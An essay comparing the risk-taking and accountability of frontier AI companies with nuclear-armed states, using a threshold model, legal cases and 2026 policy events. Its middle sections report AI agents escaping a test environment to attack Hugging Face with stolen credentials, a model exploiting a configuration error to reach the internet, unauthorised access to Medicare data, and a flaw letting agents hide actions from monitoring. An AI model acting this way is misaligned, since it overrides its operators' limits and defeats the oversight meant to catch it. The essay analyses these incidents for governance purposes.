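Many people object to private AI development because companies do it for money. They may mean that taking a risk for profit is morally worse than taking the same risk for a better reason, or that the pursuit of profit leads companies to take larger risks. Accident records could not settle the first claim, because it is about motives. The second is a prediction that could be true even if every executive had excellent motives.

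### Motive and permissibility

In *Moral Dimensions*, the philosopher Scanlon (2008) distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning. Permissibility depends on the considerations for and against the act, while meaning depends on the agent's reasons for doing it and affects how other people should regard him. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what he ought to do, but the man has little reason to be grateful.

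Scanlon applies the distinction to bombing. One pilot bombs an arms factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while another bombs the same number of civilians to terrorise a city. Scanlon thinks only the second is clearly wrong because destroying the factory brings a military advantage that might justify the deaths, and terror has no such justification. Many people instead explain the difference by the pilots' aims. On Scanlon's view, a pilot who hates the civilians may bomb the factory if a pilot who pities them may. Judith Jarvis Thomson had similarly argued that a pilot would be looking in the wrong place if he examined his own intentions to find out whether he may drop the bombs.

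Suppose a company runs the 1% project for money and a government agency runs it for national security. To isolate motive, assume that both projects would earn the same revenue and give the same protection against a foreign rival, but that the company's directors care only about the revenue and the agency's officials only about the protection. A farmer in Kenya faces the same risk of death from either project. If the protection is enough to justify that risk to her, it also justifies the company's project, even though the directors don't care about it. If the protection is not enough, the officials' sincere concern for it doesn't justify the agency's project. The difference in motive therefore doesn't make the project permissible for one and impermissible for the other.

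People who disagree are often comparing projects with different effects without noticing. They imagine that the company's project produces luxuries for its owners and the government's produces safety. The government's project may then be easier to justify, but because of its effects rather than its motive.

The two acts can still differ in meaning. The farmer could reasonably resent directors who risk her life to raise the share price. But she might also resent officials who thought only about their own country, and a company's founder may be frightened for humanity while a minister wants to win an election. DuPont built the plutonium plant in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Forgoing a profit may have been honourable, but it didn't make the plutonium any less dangerous.

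The law often punishes killing for pay more severely, which a critic might raise as an objection. But murder is wrong even without the payment, so the payment affects how much we blame the murderer. We can understand the Israeli court's objection to private prisons in the same way, since prisoners may find it degrading that someone profits from locking them up.

Scanlon accepts that an agent's reasons can affect whether an act is permissible, but in *Moral Dimensions* he claims, as Grover puts it, that they "rarely" do. The rules for trustees look like an exception, but they concern a trustee's interests rather than his motives. If a trustee buys the trust's property for himself, the beneficiaries can usually undo the sale, even if he paid a fair price and his motives were pure. OpenAI's charter claims a fiduciary duty to humanity, so a large financial stake in the decision to launch a model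 undermines the company's claim to decide on humanity's behalf. The same rule would equally exclude a minister who owned shares in the project.

Motives also help us predict what people will do. Someone who runs a risk for money will probably run another if it pays, which is the concern behind the claim that pursuing profit makes the risk greater.

### When a gamble pays

Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion is considering a launch that would add $200 billion to its value if all goes well, but would destroy the company and kill everyone if it causes a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the launch is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 200 is greater than *p* × 1,000, which is true whenever *p* is below 200/1,200, or about 17%. This calculation leaves out the deaths, although a 17% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to more than 1.3 billion expected deaths.

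A government might expect the same launch to bring the public $2 trillion in benefits. If it values each life at an illustrative $1 million and counts only its 340 million citizens, a catastrophe costs $340 trillion, and the government should not launch if the risk exceeds 2/342, or about 0.6%. If it counts all eight billion people, the cost is $8,000 trillion and the limit falls to about 0.025%. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, which would make both government limits over ten times stricter.

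The company accepts about 29 times as much risk as the government that counts only its citizens, and that government accepts about 23 times as much as one that counts everybody. Both gaps arise because the decision-maker does not count most of the people who would die. A company does not count them because they are not its owners, and a government because they are not its citizens. A decision-maker with less to lose accepts even more risk. A start-up worth $50 billion with the same $200 billion prize would gain on average from any launch with a risk below 80%.

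Competition changes these limits. Suppose again that a foreign rival's project carries a 3% risk. If the rival launches and we do not, our company loses $300 billion in value and our country loses $3 trillion. The table shows the limits with and without this rival.

| Who decides | Limit with no rival | Limit if the rival launches whatever we do | Limit if our launch would stop the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
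| Company | 17% | 42% | 43% |
| Government counting 340 million citizens | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Government counting 8 billion people | 0.025% | at most 0.025% | 3.0% |

If the rival will launch whatever the company does, the company compares being worth $1,200 billion after a safe launch with $700 billion if it holds back, so it accepts any risk from its own launch below about 42% (1 − 700/1,200). The 3% risk from the rival's launch doesn't change this limit, because the company faces it either way. The government that counts everyone's interests has no reason to relax its limit, because one country's lost lead is another's gain and a second launch only adds danger.

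If our launch would stop the rival's, every limit rises. The most impartial government now accepts a risk of up to 3% instead of 0.025%, 120 times as much. On these assumptions it is right to do so, because launching at a 2.9% risk is better than letting the rival launch at 3%. But two impartial governments could each accept a 3% risk only because each expects the other to go ahead, and an agreement to stop would let both return to 0.025%. Racing can therefore lead even a decision-maker with no interest in profit to take very large risks, and it leads a company that already accepted 17% to accept even more.

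### What the calculation leaves out

Real companies are probably more cautious than the model, because their owners and staff would die too. Valuing the lives of 5,000 employees at $1 million each hardly changes the result, since it adds only $5 billion to the loss, but people usually value their own lives far more highly than that. A founder with $10 billion would gain $2 billion from a successful launch, and few people would accept a 17% chance of death to become a fifth richer. However, a founder who would accept a 1% risk for himself would still be exposing everybody else to forty times the impartial government's limit.

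Most shareholders should also be more cautious than the company. An investor with 1% of her wealth in the company increases her total wealth by 0.2% if a launch succeeds and loses everything in a catastrophe, so she should accept at most about a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Her limit is stricter than the government's when it counts only its citizens. But directors can't learn this from the share price, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Share prices do respond to smaller failures, such as a model that leaks customers' data. The profit motive may therefore lead a company to guard against frequent, visible harms but neglect a small risk of human extinction.

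The benefits could also be much larger than $2 trillion. If a launch prevented 80 million early deaths, the government that counts everyone could accept a risk of about 1%. It would accept as much risk as the company only if the benefits reached $1,600 trillion, equivalent to saving 1.6 billion lives. The exact limits depend on guesses like these, but the order of the three decision-makers by how much risk they would accept is hard to reverse.

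The most doubtful assumption is that governments try to maximise anybody's welfare. Governments consist of people who want promotion, re-election and larger budgets. A president who expects to lose office unless an AI project succeeds has a private stake in it much like a founder's.

### Companies under pressure in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, explaining that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone (Anthropic, 2026). In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the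 company also mentioned "heightened competition".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it commits to delaying a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic makes a similar promise if all competitors have strong safety measures, but elsewhere says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

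Much as in the table, the risk Anthropic will accept now depends on its rivals. It is less clear whether profit explains the change, since a charity or a government with the same beliefs about its rivals could have written the same policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and he considers blaming competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. The old promise was valuable mainly because it would hold when keeping it became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened.

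OpenAI's conduct provides some evidence on the other side. In August 2026 it paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. Meanwhile, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

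In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

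These decisions show that a company in a race sometimes gives up speed for safety, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so when the sacrifice is large. Both pauses followed security failures and lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. A company that cared only about money might have done the same to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. A year-long pause that wasn't prompted by a scandal would be more convincing. The repairs also need to be checked by outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

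Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may provide a harder test. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could "greatly reduce the risk". But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

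That pressure will be considerable. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of this within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash even before the share sale, so it could afford to delay its next model for a long time, but not to lose its customers to a competitor for several years.

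### What states wanted from the bomb

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that states build nuclear weapons for reasons besides protection, even though they do not sell them. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) sets out three models of the decision. In the security model, a state responds to foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, the weapons benefit politicians, scientists or military services. In the norms model, they symbolise a modern and important country.

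India's first nuclear test, in 1974, is one of Sagan's main examples of domestic politics influencing nuclear decisions. China had tested a bomb ten years earlier, so a security threat alone does not explain the timing well. India's nuclear scientists had long pressed for a test, and Indira Gandhi's government was unpopular during a recession and a railway strike. Her support rose after the test. Sagan explains France's bomb partly by its leaders' belief that a great power had to have one.

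*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and argues in reply that security concerns also lie behind the domestic politics and the norms. That may well be right about why states want weapons at all, and it is compatible with Sagan's more modest point that officials can gain personally from a programme that endangers other people. A prime minister who tests a bomb to win votes has no nobler a motive than a chief executive seeking profit, and on Scanlon's view their motives do not settle whether either may act.

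Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), examined accidents inside the American military. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots went to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Nobody had thought to cancel a missile test planned for the next day, so the Air Force launched the missile from a base in California where it had recently put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

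No shareholder gained from any of this. Sagan blames complicated systems in which small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and organisations whose members protect their own careers and units. Commanders had reasons to value readiness over safety, and secrecy helped them hide their mistakes, so the organisation learned less from accidents than it should have. An AI agency that reported to a defence ministry could have all these problems even if it did not seek profit.

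There is too little evidence to compare accident rates. States have had nuclear weapons for more than eighty years without a nuclear war, but nobody knows how much of that was luck, and companies have only recently begun to build systems that might be dangerous on the same scale. The case that profit adds danger therefore depends mainly on the theoretical model. That case is fairly good, because a company can keep the gains from launching a system while other people bear most of the losses. But competition, secrecy and career ambitions would still create risk if the profit were removed.

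### Public-benefit companies, trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal structures that are supposed to keep profit from overriding safety. Each is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

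Even a weak duty of this kind could matter a great deal. If the company in the model gave everyone else's gains and losses one-hundredth of the weight it gave its own, its limit would fall from 17% to about 0.3%, below that of the government that counted only its citizens. But the law does not tell directors what weight to use, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell quoted in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, thinks the duty will really be tested when the public benefit becomes costly.

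Anthropic has also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, the power to elect four of its seven directors. The trust's control is less secure than this majority suggests. Head Topics reports that nobody can appoint or remove the fourth of these directors without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It also notes that the company has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

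This structure protects Anthropic quite well from outside investors, who cannot outvote the founders or the trust, but much less from the founders' wish to win. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their interest in money, but someone who believes their company is the safest may race harder than someone who only wants to be rich.

OpenAI's arrangement has almost the opposite weakness. Since October 2025 a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company and appointed its directors. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that, on safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than a duty to balance the two. But the foundation began with about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, so its charitable budget depends heavily on OpenAI's commercial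 success. The foundation's board and the company's board also had mostly the same members.

An earlier version of this structure failed in November 2023. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. The dispute may not have been mainly about safety, but it showed that a board with full legal control and no financial stake could lose to people who had such a stake.

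### Who gets the benefits

AI companies sell their products to people who choose to buy them, whereas a nuclear deterrent is supposed to protect everyone in a country, whether or not they want it. Economists call such protection a public good. A risk seems easier to justify to people who share in the benefit.

Suppose two villages lie below a dam that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting, and only one of them gets electricity from it. The village without electricity has a complaint that the other lacks, because it bears the danger only for other people's benefit. If the owner starts giving it free power, that complaint gets weaker, but the villagers can still object that nobody asked them. Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving may be such a system, since most people endangered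 by other people's cars also benefit from cars.

The threshold model shows how large the advantage would have to be. If the $2 trillion in benefits were shared equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get $250. At $1 million a life, that compensates for a 0.025% risk of death, so the government that counts everyone accepts no greater risk. Compensating people for the 1% project at the same rate would take about $10,000 each, or some $80 trillion altogether. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the offer price, that was worth about $55 billion, or $7 for each person alive, which would compensate for a risk of seven in a million.

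AI companies could fairly reply that their products benefit people who never buy them. A cure discovered with AI could reach a Kenyan farmer who has never used a chatbot, and it might be worth far more to her than $250. But she can't count on getting it, and the owners will profit first. A government could spread the money more widely, for example by taking shares in the companies and paying its citizens a dividend, but she wouldn't receive it because she is a citizen of another country.

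The benefits and dangers of deterrence are also shared less evenly than its defenders suggest. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska, and one argument for them is that an enemy would have to use many of its warheads to destroy them. People who farm near the silos would therefore face much of an attack for the sake of Americans elsewhere. Most of them at least belong to the country the missiles are meant to protect, whereas someone who starved in Brazil after the same war might have gained nothing from the missiles.

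A state's risk can therefore be easier to justify to its own citizens than a company's risk taken mainly for its owners, if the state's benefits are widely shared. A company could gain the same advantage by sharing its benefits widely. If it gave everyone on Earth an equal share of its profits, it could justify the risk to the Kenyan farmer better than a government that protected only its own citizens, but she could still object that neither had asked her.

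## Who can stop the risk-taker and make it answer

Accountability can protect people who never had a vote. The farmer in Kenya will be safer if somebody can stop a project that becomes too dangerous, even if nobody asks for her permission. Others can demand information and refuse approval before a risky activity starts, halt it while it is going on, and afterwards punish whoever was responsible and make them repair the damage.

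| Moment | Nuclear states | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before: disclosure and approval | Began in secret; in democracies, legislatures now vote on budgets; foreigners approve nothing | Publish results of tests they mostly choose themselves; the EU can demand documents; no US agency can refuse a release |
| During: power to halt | A legislature can cut off money; no outside body can enforce a halt | Courts and regulators can order changes, and the EU can restrict sales; OpenAI chose its own pauses in 2026 |
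| After: sanction and repair | Immune from most lawsuits; pay what their legislatures decide | Face fines, lawsuits and criminal investigations; cannot pay more than they are worth |

### The advantage of having a government above you

A company operates under at least one government that can inspect it, fine it or close it. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the private owner of the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down its reactors, because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The owner could not restart them until 1989.

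Nobody can force a nuclear state to stop taking such risks or to answer for them. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear bombs above ground in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid dropping fallout on them while it considered the case, but France denied that the court had jurisdiction and continued testing that summer and the next. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear states for failing to pursue disarmament. Six of them had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so those cases never began. The court dismissed the other three in 2016. Its judges split eight to eight on the case against Britain, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The UN Security Council could in theory order a state to stop, but the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises can each veto its decisions.

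A democracy has some control over its own weapons. In 1992 the US Congress suspended nuclear testing for nine months and set strict limits on any later tests, although President George H. W. Bush objected. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. Voters can also remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. People abroad don't have these controls, and they may have more power over American companies than over the US government, since their own governments can fine a company that does business in their territory but cannot fine the United States.

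Amodei made a related comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he ranked those who might use AI to seize power. The ranking does not cover accidents. He placed companies below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other autocracies with large data centres, writing that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). One reason was that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal. A government that wanted to do the same things could change the law.

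We can apply the swap test by supposing that a US government laboratory had caused the cyberattack for which California is now suing OpenAI. Under the US Constitution, a US state generally cannot regulate or penalise a federal agency unless Congress allows it. California's attorney general could therefore have complained publicly but probably could not have sued for penalties. Judged by accountability, the company looks better than the federal government in this case.

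The argument depends on governments using their powers. A regulator protects nobody if it does not know what a company is doing or does not want to confront it. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence about both problems.

### What governments knew

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

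OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites this as evidence of serious gaps in the company's monitoring, and alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. OpenAI also told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though most of these cases may have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

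Another OpenAI model had already got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address. The company said the model had not accessed any personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

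A government that learns about a breach twelve weeks later, from the company responsible, cannot halt it. Members of Congress who wanted to know about the wartime bomb similarly had to rely on the War Department. OpenAI has since become more open. In September it published the first six incident reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). But the company designed the framework itself. A month later it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

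When developers disclose a model's risks before release, they usually do so in a system card, which describes the model's dangerous abilities, its misbehaviour in tests and the safeguards against both. A card may report how much the model helps with making biological weapons and whether it tries to deceive its testers. The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and decides what to leave out. Outside groups such as METR, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, also test some models, but usually with limited time and access. Nobody checks a whole card the way auditors check a company's accounts.

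System cards also come too late for some dangers, because developers publish them when they release a model. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even complete system cards for every released model would not have informed the public about it.

Outside researchers may now learn more about OpenAI's models. Inc. Russia reports that the company has started a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. This is more than a nuclear weapons laboratory would show to outsiders, but OpenAI can still decide what they see. Apollo, which will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance,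 and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models itself and require corrections, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security and independent testing. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model.

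But the unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Information Age, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misbehaving agents, using about 7,000 specialised chips and its own AI models. A small public office could not repeat that search, so it would have to rely on the company's results or on people inside the company. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel for employees, but its complaints tool for the public does not cover the duties specific to general-purpose models (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*).

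### Whether governments would act

Governments have asked questions and opened investigations. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details of the attack. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and expected to demand information from them (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). In November Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had entered banks' networks (Soha, *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*).

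California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November and alleging that it endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes to how the company tests its models and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. The lawsuit shows that a government can act against a company that makes it richer. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

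It is less clear that the lawsuit will achieve much. OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to his complaint. The company replies that it has shared information constructively, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled yet. California is also asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on its review in a day. (A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure.)

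The EU can impose more serious fines, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $70 billion a year, close to Anthropic's latest rate, the maximum would be about $2.1 billion. A company might willingly pay that to keep a launch that adds $200 billion to its value, as in the earlier model of a profitable gamble. The EU can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Losing European customers could cost a company far more than a fine.

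Using that power may be politically risky. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A powerful government's backing can therefore partly protect a company from foreign regulators. Restricting sales in Europe also wouldn't by itself stop a training run in California.

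The US government is much better placed to stop a private company, but Congress has passed no law that would let an agency do so. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that members of both parties want more safeguards and that even narrow attempts at regulation have failed. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. A day before the FTC's inquiry became public, technology leaders signed an accord at the White House that Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) describes as self-regulatory.

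Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest there, but it set up a task force on the breaches and is considering mandatory reporting. Altman declined to appear before its parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon instead. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during testing and can raise an alarm if one uses the internet improperly, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This monitoring let it warn the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. The questioning had some effect, and it's hard to think of a nuclear state that has sent a senior official to apologise to a foreign parliament within four months of an accident. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted only two and a half days, so a 48-hour warning would have left little time to intervene.

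### What nuclear states paid for their tests

If nobody halts a dangerous activity in time, the people it harms can seek compensation from those responsible. Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about a hundred nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada, and the wind carried fallout over towns in Utah, Arizona and Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued the government over cancers and deaths in Allen v. United States.

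Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of their claims as examples. In 1984 he found that officials had negligently failed to measure the fallout properly and to warn people about it, and he awarded about $2.7 million in ten of the cases. An appeals court overturned the result in 1987 because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its permission. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 had given general permission to sue the United States, but not over decisions that involve official discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The appeals judges held that this exception covered decisions about how to monitor the tests and what to tell the public, so the government was immune even if officials had been careless. Judge Monroe McKay agreed reluctantly and remarked that the old rule that the king can do no wrong had survived the American Revolution. The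 Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

A reasonable argument for some immunity is that if people could sue over every policy that harmed them, unelected judges would end up deciding how to defend the country. But this is a much weaker reason for not compensating victims, since a government can keep its freedom to test bombs and still pay the people who get cancer as a result. Congress also extended the protection to private firms. Under a 1984 law, anyone who sued a contractor over its work on nuclear tests had to sue the United States instead, and then faced the same immunity.

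Congress eventually paid some of the victims voluntarily. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 apologised to them on the nation's behalf and offered fixed sums to people with certain diseases: $50,000 for those who had lived downwind of the tests, $75,000 for those who had taken part in them, and $100,000 for uranium miners. By the time the programme lapsed in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 claimants, or roughly $63,000 each. Congress renewed it in July 2025, raised most payments to $100,000, and extended it to people in New Mexico who had lived downwind of the Trinity test almost eighty years earlier.

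The Marshall Islanders did worse. In 1986, when the islands became self-governing, the United States set up a $150 million fund in what the agreement called a full settlement of all claims. A tribunal that began assessing the damage two years later awarded about $2.3 billion to the people of four atolls for the loss and contamination of their land, including just over $1 billion for Rongelap. It paid only about $3.9 million of this, less than 0.2%, before the money ran out. It also awarded about $96 million for illnesses and paid roughly three-quarters of that. The United States points out that it has given the affected communities a total of more than $600 million, including medical care and resettlement. American courts dismissed the Bikinians' lawsuit for the remaining compensation, and Congress has never paid it.

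A company that had run the same tests could not have claimed sovereign immunity. It might have lost in court and paid, or gone bankrupt and left the victims with even less than the government gave them. A rich state can afford compensation that few companies could, but it can also decide how much it owes. A tribunal recognised the islanders' losses, but they had no way to make the United States cover them.

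### Private reactors and a legal cap

Nuclear power stations are a mixed case, because private companies run most American reactors but the law limits what they would owe after an accident. In the 1950s, manufacturers and electricity companies said they would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and capped their liability at the combined $560 million.

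Congress later made the industry provide most of the money itself. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16.3 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do. Sharing the cost usefully gives every operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the cap.

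The cost of a worse accident could easily exceed the American limit. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then roughly $120 billion, more than seven times that limit. Japanese law set no cap on what the operator owed, but the company could not pay, so the state lent it money and took control of it. The public therefore bore part of the cost even without a cap.

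People who lived near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the liability cap, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. Congress had openly decided that the country should have private nuclear power and that the public should bear part of the risk. The state authorised the risk, and companies supplied the electricity. Frontier AI developers have no formal cap on their liability and no duty to insure against a catastrophe, but their liability is limited in practice to what they own.

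### No repair after extinction

The most a court could take from the company in the earlier model is its entire value, $1,000 billion. At $1 million per life, that would cover one eight-thousandth of the damage from killing eight billion people. Compensation and punishment also require survivors, and after a permanent loss of human control, people might survive but have no court able to help them.

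The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter the company beforehand either. In the model, a catastrophe already destroys the company, so making it liable for every death would take away nothing more and would not make it more cautious. Nor could anyone punish a president who ordered the same launch.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could impose punitive damages for smaller accidents, based on how much worse they might have been. Suppose an escaped AI agent did a few million dollars of damage but had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. That is 8,000 expected deaths, or $8 billion at $1 million per death, almost four times the maximum EU fine for a company with $70 billion in revenue. Penalties of that size would give companies a reason to prevent near misses.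 But a court would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows, and a catastrophe might come without any smaller accident first.

Protection against civilisation-scale risk has to come mostly from the power to halt a project before the harm is irreversible, and from the information needed to use that power in time. If the danger could develop within hours, the only reliable way to halt the project may be to refuse permission at the start. Payments to fallout victims and lawsuits over stolen data still matter to the people harmed, and governments can learn from them what to look for, but they do little to make extinction less likely.

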